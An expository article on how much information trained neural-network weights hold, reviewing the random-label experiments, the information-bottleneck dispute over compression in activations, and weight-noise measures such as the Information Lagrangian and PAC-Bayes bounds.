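# How many weights in a large neural network are informative after training

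## Weights, training and the dispute over unused capacity

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. Some published language models have more than a trillion. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. Together with the network's design, they determine everything the network computes.

Researchers disagree about how many of these weights carry information after training. They disagree partly about facts and partly because "informative" covers several properties that need not occur together. The answer helps determine whether a network has room for behaviour that ordinary tests miss, and how hard the network is to interpret.

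### Networks, loss and gradient descent

Most networks consist of layers. A layer takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a table of weights *W*, and passes each result through a simple fixed function φ to give the output φ(*Wx*). A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. The outputs, called activations, become the inputs of the next layer. The same weights are used for every input, so only the activations change from one input to the next.

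Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, the average error on a set of examples. For an image classifier, an example is a picture with its correct label. For a language model, it is a token (a word or a piece of one) together with the text before it. If the model gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks.

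Gradient descent lowers the loss *L* in small steps. For each weight *w*, the computer calculates the slope ∂*L*/∂*w*, which is how fast the loss would change if only that weight changed slightly. It then replaces *w* with *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Each step normally uses a small batch of examples, and a full pass through the training data is called an epoch. Under this rule, a weight that never affects the loss keeps its random starting value.

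### Bits, nats and mutual information

The entropy of a random quantity *Y* is *H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*), the average number of bits needed to record it. If half the photographs in a collection show cats and half show dogs, the label of a randomly chosen photograph has an entropy of 1 bit. If a rule guesses the animal correctly 90% of the time for both cats and dogs, the entropy left in the label given the guess is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The mutual information between guess and label is the reduction in entropy, 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

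A coin toss for each photograph also has an entropy of 1 bit, but its mutual information with the label is zero. A number can take many bits to record and still be useless for predicting anything of interest. This matters for weights because they begin as random numbers.

Natural logarithms give the same quantities in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so 0.53 bits is 0.37 nats. Researchers usually state a language model's loss in nats per token, or as a perplexity, the exponential of that loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of 2.08 nats (3 bits) and a perplexity of 8. *Manacá-1B* (2026), which describes a Brazilian-Portuguese model, reports an initial training loss of 11.41 nats, about the same as guessing among 90,000 equally likely tokens. The final loss on text held out from training was 2.07 nats, a perplexity of 7.96.

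### The random-label puzzle

A network is over-parametrised when it has more weights than it needs to fit its training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can reproduce any labelling of *n* examples, each consisting of *d* numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so about 123,000 weights could fit any labels for all of them. The main network in the paper's experiments had 1,649,402 weights. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent would find them.

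Experiments showed that gradient descent can find weights that fit random labels. Researchers replaced the true training labels with random ones and trained again with the same settings. The network, a small version of the Inception image classifier, still reached 100% accuracy on its training images, but scored 9.78% on new images, no better than chance among ten classes. With the true labels and no measures against overfitting, the same network reached 100% in training and 85.75% on new images. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fit 95.20% of the random training labels.

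The result posed a problem for statistical learning theory. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain to philosophers in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the theory guarantees that training error is a good guide to error on new data only if the set of functions a method can choose from has limited capacity, meaning limited flexibility to fit arbitrary data. A neural network's capacity tends to grow with its number of weights. The theory gives no useful guarantee for a method that can fit any labels, and practitioners expected such a method to learn noise and predict badly. *Deep learning* (2021), written by statisticians, therefore described networks that fit their training data perfectly and still predict well as appearing to contradict accepted statistical wisdom.

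Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the problem can't be resolved by supposing that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple subset of the functions a network can express. If that subset were simple in the classical sense, training on random labels would have left a high training error, but it left almost none. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the experiment shows that guarantees based on architecture alone are too weak, but leaves open guarantees that also use the data, the size of the weights or how far the trained network compresses.

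Fitting random labels doesn't show that a network uses all its weights either. Random labels for 60,000 images in ten classes contain 60,000 × log₂ 10, or about 199,000, bits of information, which is an eighth of a bit per weight in Inception. The number of weights is also an unreliable measure of flexibility. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family of curves sin(α*x*), which has one adjustable number but infinite capacity by the standard definition, because a sufficiently precise α can encode any labelling of suitably placed points.

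### Two training regimes

The classifiers in these experiments had little data and ample computing power, whereas language models usually have the reverse. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (Xiao, 2024) compared the two cases. When an image network trained on CIFAR-10, its errors on training and test images fell together at first, then separated as the training error approached its minimum. For language models trained on web text, the training and test losses stayed close throughout, even when model size increased 500-fold and computing increased 250,000-fold.

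The ratio of data to weights explains much of this. Inception had more than 27 weights for every image in CIFAR-10. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights and trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 21 tokens per weight. The smaller one has 284 billion weights and trained on 32 trillion tokens, or about 113 per weight. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks of weights. The average weight in the larger model is therefore used for only about 3% of the tokens.

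Such a model cannot drive its training loss to zero by memorising. Suppose each of the 33 trillion tokens carried 3 bits that no rule could predict, roughly the loss that remained for Manacá-1B. Recording them would take 99 trillion bits, but 1.6 trillion weights of 16 bits each can hold at most 25.6 trillion. Also, in a single pass through the data, the computer measures the loss on each passage before the model has trained on it, so the training loss is close to the loss on new text. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) recommended single-pass training partly for this reason, reporting that overfitting does not occur under it.

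Which regime a network falls into depends mainly on the amount of data and the number of passes, and only loosely on whether it trains on images or text. A standard ImageNet classifier that Xiao trained reached only about 81% accuracy on its own training images. Language models can overfit when they see the same text repeatedly. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) describes three models that made 20 passes over a small corpus. The largest, with 1.3 billion weights, ended with a training loss of 1.86 nats and a validation loss of 2.72, slightly worse than the validation loss of 2.66 for a model about a quarter of its size. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit to repeated data more than other models do.

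"At convergence" has two meanings. For a classifier that fits its data perfectly, it means that the loss and its slopes are close to zero, so further steps would change little. Many other settings of the weights would fit the data equally well. For a language model, it usually means that the planned training schedule has ended. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* calls its models fully converged partly because the learning rate had fallen to zero, which would stop any network's weights from changing, whatever its loss.

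DeepSeek's later model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) trained at a constant learning rate for 28 trillion tokens, apart from a short warm-up. The rate then fell to a tenth of that value by 40 trillion tokens and stayed there until the run ended at 45 trillion. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a Tamil language model, describes a schedule with no fixed length, since a short final decay can finish the training from any point in the constant stage. Manacá-1B's validation loss was still falling when its schedule ended. Any count of informative weights in a language model therefore depends on when training stopped, and a longer run might give a different count.

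### Two positions on spare weights

Researchers still disagree about what large networks do with their extra weights. One view is that the extra weights mainly help the search, by giving gradient descent more candidate solutions, and that the solution it finds can still be small. The lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a trained network contains a much smaller subnetwork able to perform as well, is consistent with this view.

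Supporters of the search position draw on *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025). Its central idea is the soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that rules none out. The simplest example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of *x*. When the points lie on a straight line, the polynomial settles on that line, but it can still use the higher powers to fit noise. Its many coefficients do no harm because it uses the extra ones only when lower powers can't fit the data.

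A theorem quantifies this idea. If a trained network compresses to *C* bits, in a self-delimiting code fixed before anyone sees the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new data exceeds its training error by at most √((*C* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2*n*)), where *n* is the number of independent training examples. The number of weights does not appear in this bound. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 10,000 bits has a bound of about 26 percentage points. If the code used 32 bits for each of Inception's 1.6 million weights, the bound would be far above 100 percentage points, too high to be useful. Wilson adds that larger networks often compress to a smaller total size after training than smaller ones do.

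Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that simplicity explains as much as this suggests, because a network with a short description in one code can have a long one in another. The theorem still holds, since the code must be chosen in advance, but it can certify only a network that turns out to be compressible. It doesn't explain why training should find such networks. Wilson suggests that compressible solutions occupy far more of the space of possible weights than overfitted ones, but grants that the stronger preference for them in larger networks is not yet fully explained.

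The opposing view is that well-trained language models waste little of their capacity. If a useful general rule takes up only some of the weights, training continues to add others, because predictions of internet text can nearly always improve. Any weights left over can be used to memorise detail that no short rule will generate, which makes up much of what people write about, in history and biology for example. People who take this view suspect that reports of highly compressible networks come mostly from poorly trained models or from lax standards for what counts as damage. They also distrust estimates of the effective number of parameters that rest on a small number of eigenvalues.

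*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) offers some support for the idea that networks learn one thing after another. It finds that the loss on many individual tokens in context drops fairly abruptly, at widely different stages of training, even though the average loss falls smoothly. This is evidence that learning continues, but it does not show that the learning happens in previously idle weights, since a network could also improve by reorganising weights already in use.

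The positions differ most clearly over what should happen as networks grow. If extra weights help because they make it easier for training to find a small solution, the fraction of weights that can be removed without harm should rise with size. If language models fill their capacity, that fraction should stay modest in any model with enough training. Each position is best supported for a different kind of network. Much of the evidence for small solutions comes from image classifiers, and Wilson accepts that large language models are in many cases not over-parametrised. But a loss that never reaches zero proves only that the model has more to learn. Some weights might still be idle because gradient descent fails to find a use for them.

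### What "informative" can stand for

Part of the dispute is about what "informative" means. A network might spread one piece of information across many weights, so that deleting weights does damage even though few of them hold anything distinct. Whether those weights count as informative depends on whether the criterion is the damage done by deleting them or the distinct information each one holds.

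- Does the weight's value tolerate noise? If a random nudge hardly changes the loss, a few bits are enough to specify the weight.
- Does the value look random? A weight can be indistinguishable from a random draw and still be one that the network depends on.
- Does the weight lie in a flat direction? Changing two weights together may leave the loss almost unchanged where changing either alone would raise it.
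- Does the weight survive removal? If the loss rises when the weight becomes zero, the network was using it. If the loss stays put, the weight may have done nothing, or other weights may do the same work.
- Does the weight store data? It may help the network reproduce particular training examples without contributing to any general rule.
- Does the weight matter only on rare inputs? If removing it adds 5 nats of loss on one token in a million and nothing elsewhere, the average loss rises by 0.000005 nats, too little for most tests to detect.

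## Information about inputs held in a network's activations

The amount of information a network's activations hold about its inputs is a poor guide to how many weights matter. Naftali Tishby, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and his collaborators used measurements of this quantity in an influential argument that a network's final weights are largely random. They proposed that training makes each layer discard information about the input that it doesn't need, and they inferred from the way this seemed to happen that single weights have little meaning. Later work has undermined several steps of the argument.

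### The information bottleneck

Let *X* be the input to a network, *Y* the correct label and *T* the list of activations in one layer. The information bottleneck is the problem of finding the *T* that minimises

*I*(*X*;*T*) − β *I*(*T*;*Y*).

The first term is the mutual information between the activations and the input, so minimising it favours layers that retain little information about the input. The second is the mutual information between the activations and the label. It is subtracted, which favours layers that retain the information needed for the prediction. The constant β is the number of bits about the input that one bit about the label offsets.

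Suppose a collection contains four equally common pictures: a cat indoors, a cat outdoors, a dog indoors and a dog outdoors. The label is the animal. A layer's score is the number of bits it holds about the picture minus β times the number it holds about the label, and lower scores are better. A layer that keeps everything has 2 bits about the picture and 1 about the label, so it scores 2 − β. A layer that keeps only the animal scores 1 − β, and one that gives the same activations for every picture scores 0. When β is 3, the scores are −1, −2 and 0, so keeping only the animal is best. When β is 0.5, they are 1.5, 0.5 and 0, so keeping nothing is best.

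Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so the activations' exact mutual information with the input or the label cannot increase from one layer to the next. The weights affect this quantity only through the activations they produce.

### Two phases in a small network

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) measured both terms in a network with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons and only a few hundred weights. The network was trained to sort the 4,096 possible strings of 12 binary digits, all equally likely, into two classes of about the same size. Its activation function was tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. To estimate the mutual information, the researchers divided this range into 30 equal bins, recorded which bin each activation fell into, and counted the combinations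 over all 4,096 inputs. They trained 50 networks from different random starting weights.

All 50 networks followed much the same course. During the first few hundred epochs, which Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the fitting phase, *I*(*T*;*Y*) rose as the networks learned the labels. *I*(*X*;*T*) then fell over thousands of epochs, in a compression phase. During compression, networks trained on 85% of the inputs mostly kept or gained information about the label, whereas those trained on only 5% lost much of it. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

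They attributed compression to the noise in gradient descent. Each batch of examples gives a slightly different slope for each weight. Early in training the average slope was much larger than the variation between batches, so the weights moved steadily towards a lower loss. After about 350 epochs the variation dominated, and the weights moved almost as in a random walk, or diffusion, among settings with low training error. They argued that such a walk spreads the weights as widely as the error allows, which maximises *H*(*X*|*T*), the uncertainty about the input that remains once the activations are known. Because *I*(*X*;*T*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*T*) and *H*(*X*) doesn't change, the layer's information about the input falls.

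If most of training is a random walk, the final weights should be largely random. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby found no sign of connections shrinking to zero and very little correlation between the incoming weights of different neurons in a layer. They concluded that a huge number of different networks perform almost equally well, and that attempts to interpret single weights, or even single neurons, "can be meaningless".

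### Activation functions and bins

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the compression phase using the original code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With this change, information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. The same difference between tanh and ReLU appeared in larger networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and with two other ways of estimating mutual information.

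A single neuron shows why. Its activation is tanh(*wx*), where *x* is drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. When *w* is small, the activations fall into a few bins near zero. As *w* grows, they spread over more bins and the estimated information rises. Once *w* is very large, nearly every activation is close to −1 or 1, so almost all of them fall into two bins and the estimate drops to about 1 bit. Weights usually grow during training, so the estimate for a tanh network rises and then falls. With ReLU, half the activations are zero and the rest keep spreading out as *w* grows, so the estimate keeps rising.

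The bins are part of the measurement, not the network. Without them, two different inputs to a tanh network almost never produce exactly the same activations, so the activations identify the input. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the true mutual information is therefore infinite when the inputs are continuous and constant when they are discrete. For the 4,096 binary inputs, it is 12 bits for almost any weights. When Saxe and colleagues made the bins as fine as the computer's arithmetic precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. When they placed the bins closer together near −1 and 1, compression disappeared from most layers of the tanh network.

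Goldfeld and colleagues also added slight random noise to every neuron, which makes the mutual information finite. Low levels of noise barely changed accuracy, and an MNIST classifier made about 50 errors with or without it. In these noisy networks, information about the input fell when the activations for inputs of the same class moved so close together that the noise made them hard to tell apart. The binned estimate for ordinary networks tracks the same clustering. In the 2017 experiment, therefore, the spacing of the activations did change, but the exact information stayed the same.

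### Compression, random steps and accuracy

Compression did not require diffusion. Saxe and colleagues removed the randomness of small batches by training networks on the full data set at every step, and the tanh networks still compressed about as much. The shift from steady to noisy gradients also occurred in networks that did not compress.

They also identified a gap in the reasoning. A random walk may maximise the uncertainty about which weights a training run will end with, but *H*(*X*|*T*) is the uncertainty about which input a particular network has received, given its activations. There is no general reason why a network picked from a widely spread set of possible weights should have a high *H*(*X*|*T*).

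A network can also perform well on new data without compressing information about its inputs. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a tanh network that compressed and reached 97% test accuracy. When they trained the same network with a penalty that kept its neurons from saturating, it reached 98% with almost no compression. Saxe and colleagues found linear networks that predicted well without compressing, and tanh networks that overfitted while they compressed.

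Networks can discard irrelevant detail when a task calls for it. In a linear network with 30 useful inputs and 70 that carried only noise, the information about the noise inputs grew at first and then fell. This happened while the network was still fitting the useful inputs, and the total information about the input rose throughout. Measuring only the total can therefore miss the forgetting that the theory predicts.

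### Replies and more exact measurements

The original researchers rejected the criticism, replying on a public review site that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and offered a ReLU network that did show both phases, according to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) in *Information Bottleneck*. Saxe and colleagues tried more estimators and still found no such phases, but another group later reported them in a ReLU network using a new estimator. The 2017 paper had also anticipated part of the problem, since it argued that information measures need some noise to be useful and treated the neurons' outputs as probabilities. The critics reply that the trained networks contain no such noise.

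Shwartz-Ziv, the paper's first author, restated the two phases and the explanation by random steps in a doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). The thesis also included a study of infinitely wide networks, for which exact calculation is possible. In these networks, compression of the input contributed to good predictions on new data, but Lorenzen and colleagues note that no compression phase was observed.

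Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks whose activations could take only a limited number of values, so that they could calculate the mutual information exactly. Every layer showed a fitting phase, and the output layer always compressed. Among the hidden layers, only the last compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. The critics were therefore right that compression isn't general, but the original result was not just an artefact of the bins. A literature review, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020), concluded that reported compression often reflects the geometry of the activations and need not be a loss of information.

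Even when the information in a layer is exactly defined, it can be hard to estimate from a limited sample. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, studied layers in which each activation is 0 or 1. With *N* test examples, the estimate can't exceed log₂ *N* bits, and in a wide layer it reaches that limit because every example gives a different pattern. They calculate that 10,000 images are enough for a layer of about ten neurons. Across 375 small networks, it was common for layers to lose information about the input late in training. In 19 comparisons, less information about the input was associated with significantly lower accuracy in 12 and significantly higher accuracy in 4. Their explanation is that a layer can lose useful information as easily as useless information.

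A newer account recovers a late compression phase without a random walk. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, start from neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's last hidden layer to give nearly the same activations for all training examples of a class. They rescale these activations to a maximum length of 1 and add noise of variance σ². If *V* is the average squared distance of the activations from their class average, then

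*I*(*X*;*T*) − *I*(*T*;*Y*) ≤ *V*/(2σ²),

with information in nats. The left side is what the layer keeps about the input beyond what it keeps about the label. As the classes tighten, *V* shrinks and so does the limit on this surplus. Sakamoto and Sato prove that the tightening can lag far behind the fitting of the training data, by an amount that depends on weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero. The explanation suits many modern classifiers, but applies less directly to the 2017 networks, which used no weight decay.

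### Bottlenecks in language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, extended these measurements to large language models. They ran published training checkpoints of the OLMo2 models on 10,000 passages of web text. *X* was the current token, or up to four tokens of preceding text, and *Y* was the text that comes next. They estimated entropy from how widely a layer's activations spread over different directions. The models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights went through fitting and then a long compression, but the model with 1 billion weights did not compress. Across 47 models from several developers, the ratio *I*(*T*;*Y*)/*I*(*X*;*T*) had a correlation of 0.52 with scores on six standard tests.

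The result appears to conflict with a proof about the same kind of model. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the proof shows that different texts always give different activations under certain conditions, all of which hold for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) describes a method that recovers the exact prompt from a model's internal activations. Strictly speaking, then, the activations retain all the information in the prompt, and *I*(*X*;*T*) equals the entropy of the prompt.

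Both findings can be true, because a text can remain recoverable from tiny differences between activations even as the activations overall become concentrated in fewer directions. Conklin and colleagues say that their estimate allows comparison on a fixed sample of text but isn't the entropy of a model's true distribution. They also use a simplified version of the theoretical limit on compression. Their evidence for an orderly change in the geometry of the activations during training is stronger than their evidence that the models approach the best possible compression. *What do your logits know?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that models must approach it. Language models add each layer's input to its output, which tends to preserve information, and even their late layers hold a great deal of it.

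### From activations to a count of weights

Even if compression were general and exactly measured, it wouldn't show how many weights are informative. Suppose a neuron receives three fair coin tosses, each recorded as 1 or −1, and outputs the sign of their weighted sum. With weights (1, 0, 0) the output is the first toss, and with weights (1, 1, 1) it is the majority. In both cases the output is one fair bit, so *I*(*X*;*T*) is 1 bit and the neuron discards the other 2. But the first neuron depends on one weight and the second on all three, since setting any of the second neuron's weights to zero would produce a tie on half the inputs.

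The amount of information a layer preserves about its inputs is also a poor guide to how many of its weights are informative. A layer of three tanh neurons can preserve all 3 bits from three coin tosses with only three of its nine weights non-zero, one for each toss. Nine random weights would almost always preserve all 3 bits too.

Large image networks behave similarly. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measured how well a simple decoder could reconstruct each layer's input from its output in nine trained image classifiers. The best predictor was the layer's shape relative to its input. Reconstruction was nearly perfect wherever the layer had more outputs than the input had important directions of variation. Replacing a layer's trained weights with random ones improved reconstruction in some networks and worsened it in others.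 A layer can therefore pass on much of its input even if its weights contain nothing learned from training.

The estimate can also change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Saxe and colleagues consider two linear neurons in a row, which multiply the input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂. Multiplying *w*₁ by 10 and dividing *w*₂ by 10 leaves the output unchanged. But if the input and the noise added for the measurement both follow a bell curve with variance 1, raising *w*₁ from 1 to 10 raises the first neuron's information about the input from 0.5 to 3.3 bits, even though the network still has two weights and needs both.

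The information a network's activations hold about an input is a different quantity from the information in its weights. In one of Nothnagel and Geiger's MNIST networks, which had more than 800,000 weights, the last hidden layer ended training with little more than log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits of information about each image, roughly enough to identify the digit. That figure is for a single image, but the weights have to produce the right activations for every image. Measuring the information in the weights requires a bottleneck defined on the weights themselves.

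It also doesn't follow that weights are meaningless because they look random. Neurons that detect different things have nearly uncorrelated weights, so low correlation between neurons doesn't establish whether trained weights look random, which requires tests on the weight matrices. An unused weight keeps its random starting value, so the absence of vanishing connections isn't evidence that the weights are used. Many equally good networks can exist even if every weight has a definite effect. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a different list of weights but the same function. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings, so a weight's position in the list has no fixed meaning from one training run to the next, although its effect within a single trained network may be definite.

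## Information in the weights, measured by tolerance to noise

A weight that can tolerate a large error takes few bits to store. Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1, and an error of up to 0.5 does no harm. One bit is then enough to store it as either −0.5 or 0.5. If the error must stay below 0.001, the range splits into 1,000 intervals, and recording the right one takes about 10 bits. Adding up the bits for every weight gives a measure of the information in the weights.

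*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) traces the idea to the 1990s. In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed simplifying networks by minimising the information in their weights, but there was no efficient algorithm for this at the time. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that weights in a flat minimum, where the loss is low and changes little when the weights move, need only low precision. Achille and Soatto recast the idea as an information bottleneck in which the training data affect all later predictions only through the weights.

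### The Information Lagrangian

Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, give a general definition. It replaces the trained network with a cloud of noisy copies, whose weights follow a distribution *Q*. A second distribution *P*, the prior, describes the weights before anyone has seen the data. The Information Lagrangian is

E[loss under *Q*] + β KL(*Q*‖*P*).

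The first term is the average loss of the noisy copies, here summed over all the training examples. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(*Q*(*w*)/*P*(*w*)) over weights drawn from *Q*. It is the number of nats needed to specify a noisy copy to someone who already knows *P*, when any copy from *Q* will do. It is zero if *Q* equals *P*. The divergence is multiplied by the constant β, so one nat in the weights counts as much as β nats of loss. The information in the weights is the KL divergence of the *Q* that minimizes the whole expression.

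Both distributions are choices made for the sake of measurement, and the noise is hypothetical.

### One weight

Near a trained value *w*\* where the slope is zero, the loss is approximately its minimum plus ½*h*(*w* − *w*\*)², where *h* is the curvature. Noise with variance *s* therefore adds ½*hs* on average. Let the prior be a bell curve with variance *v* whose centre lies a distance *d* from *w*\*. If the noise also follows a bell curve, the KL divergence is

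½[*s*/*v* + *d*²/*v* − 1 + ln(*v*/*s*)].

Multiplying this by β, adding ½*hs* and setting the derivative with respect to *s* to zero gives *h* + β/*v* − β/*s* = 0, so the best noise variance is

*s* = β/(*h* + β/*v*).

High curvature makes *s* small. With no curvature, *s* equals *v*, and the noisy weight is simply a draw from the prior.

For a weight at the prior's centre (*d* = 0), with *v* = 1 and β = 0.01, the best variance is about 0.0001 when *h* is 100, and the weight contains about 4.1 nats of information. When *h* is 0.001, the best variance is 0.91 and the weight contains about 0.002 nats.

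Suppose a network has a million such weights, 10,000 with the high curvature and 990,000 with the low one, and that their effects on the loss add up. The sharp weights hold about 41,000 nats and the flat ones about 2,200, so one per cent of the weights hold 95% of the information. The noise adds 500 nats to the total loss, or 0.01 nats per example if there are 50,000 examples.

### How the choices change the answer

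This result depends heavily on β. Lowering β from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the information in each sharp weight to 6.4 nats and in each flat weight to 0.74. The flat weights then hold 92% of the information, although the network is the same and only the tolerated damage has changed, from 0.01 nats per example to about 0.001. For a weight at the prior's centre, the information depends only on *hv*/β, so making the prior's variance a hundred times larger would increase the information by the same amount.

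The prior's centre also matters, because idle weights keep their random starting values. If the prior is the distribution that produced those values, and the noise stays centred on the trained value, the term *d*²/(2*v*) adds an average of half a nat per idle weight. For 990,000 idle weights, that is 495,000 nats, more than ten times the rest of the total. Centring the prior on the actual starting values removes this addition and requires little extra information, because a short random seed can regenerate those values.

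Achille and colleagues show that the best prior on average is the distribution of final weights over all possible data sets. With that prior, the expected KL divergence equals the mutual information between the weights and the data set. In a toy model that estimates the mean of 100 numbers, they found this to be about 4 nats, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 nats under the best Gaussian prior. Nobody can compute the ideal prior for a realistic network, because that would require training on every possible data set.

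For a language model that receives further training, the natural prior is the model before that training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this prior for models trained on tasks with checkable answers. Its bounds count only the description length of the change in the weights, so what the model learned earlier does not add to that length.

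Rescaling can move information from one weight to another without changing what the network computes. In the earlier example of two linear neurons in a row, suppose each weight has a curvature of 1. At β = 0.01 and *v* = 1, each weight holds 1.8 nats of information, leaving aside distance from the prior's centre. Multiplying *w*₁ by 10 and dividing *w*₂ by 10 changes their curvatures to 0.01 and 100, and their information to 0.1 and 4.1 nats. Achille and Soatto reduce this problem by using noise that multiplies each weight and a prior that treats all scales alike. But the total probability under such a prior is infinite, which leaves an arbitrary constant in the result.

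The one-weight formula also treats weights as independent. Suppose that the loss depends only on the sum of two weights and that each has a curvature of 100. The formula gives 4.1 nats for each weight, or 8.2 for the pair. If the noise can be correlated, so that one weight goes up when the other goes down, the total is only 4.5 nats. This information is about the sum, so there is no single correct way to divide it between the two weights. Networks have many such flat directions, in which weights can change together without affecting the loss, and singular learning theory gives a different description length for them.

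### Fisher information

In a network with many weights, the curvature becomes a table called the Hessian, with one entry for every pair of weights. It is expensive to estimate. Away from a true minimum, it can also have directions of negative curvature, in which noise would lower the loss and the formula breaks down. Researchers therefore often substitute the Fisher information. For a single weight it is

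*F* = E[(∂ ln *p*(*y*|*x*)/∂*w*)²],

where *x* comes from the data and *y* from the network's own predicted probabilities. It measures how strongly the predictions respond to a small change in the weight. It is never negative, and computing it doesn't require the correct labels.

If a network predicts nearly all its training examples correctly, *F* is close to the curvature *h*, and Achille and colleagues use *F* in its place. Their noise formula has β/2 where the derivation above has β, because they leave out the factor of ½ when they expand the loss. Language models don't predict that accurately, but *F* and *h* can still agree if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Some pruning methods also score weights by curvature.

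### PAC-Bayes bounds

The amount of information in the weights limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") measures this information as KL(*Q*‖*P*), instead of the number of bits needed to describe one network, as in the compression bound given earlier. Wilson points out that KL(*Q*‖*P*) can be fewer bits because it allows for a distribution of good solutions.

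Achille and colleagues use a version by the computer scientist David McAllester. For *N* independent examples, a loss between 0 and 1 on each example and any fixed β above ½, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

test loss ≤ [training loss + (β/*N*)(KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(1/δ))] / (1 − 1/(2β)),

where both losses are averages over examples and over the noisy copies. Apart from constants, the right side is the Information Lagrangian, so minimising the Lagrangian also minimises this limit on the test loss.

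With 50,000 examples, a training loss of 0.02, β = 1 and δ = 0.05, a network holding 1,000 nats has a test loss of at most 0.08. For the imaginary network with 43,000 nats, the limit would be about 1.8, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. A useful guarantee therefore requires the total information to be small compared with the number of examples, even when most of the weights hold little.

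The guarantee covers the noisy copies, but not necessarily the trained network. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy obtained a useful bound in 2017 for a randomised three-layer network on MNIST. A later bound for Meta's language model LLaMA-2 covers versions with 2-bit weights but not the original model.

Many standard bounds on the weights of language models are too high to be useful, which *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes largely to the number of weights. A poor prior or a loose inequality can also make a bound too high, so a high bound doesn't prove that the weights hold a lot of information. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) obtained its tightest guarantees with an inequality that earlier compression-based analyses of language models had not used.

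### From noisy weights to activations

Noise in the weights also makes the activation bottleneck better defined. It makes the activations noisy, so their mutual information with the input is finite and can vary. The size of the noise depends on its effect on the loss, not on an arbitrary choice of bins. Achille and colleagues call this mutual information the effective information in the activations.

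For a single linear layer, Achille and Soatto added the activations' information about the input to a term for redundancy between neurons. They proved an upper and a lower limit on this sum, both of which rise with the information in the layer's weights. For several layers, they proved only an upper limit. They tested the connection on handwritten digits partly covered by ten small squares in random places. As they raised β, a late layer held less information about the squares but the same amount about the digit.

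If the weights hold few nats of information, the effective information in the activations must be low too, but low information in the activations doesn't establish that the weights hold little. Unused detail can also remain in the activations. Achille and colleagues accept that a decoder can reconstruct an image from a classifier's last layer, and conclude only that the classifier doesn't use the extra detail.

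### Measurements in image classifiers

Achille and Soatto returned to the experiment with random labels on CIFAR-10, this time adding β times the information in the weights to the loss. Memorising an image's random label, which is one of ten, reduces the original loss by up to ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and requires at least as much information in the weights. Memorising should therefore lower the total loss only when β is below 1. With 10,000 images, three quite different networks switched sharply from fitting the random labels to not fitting them as β approached 1.

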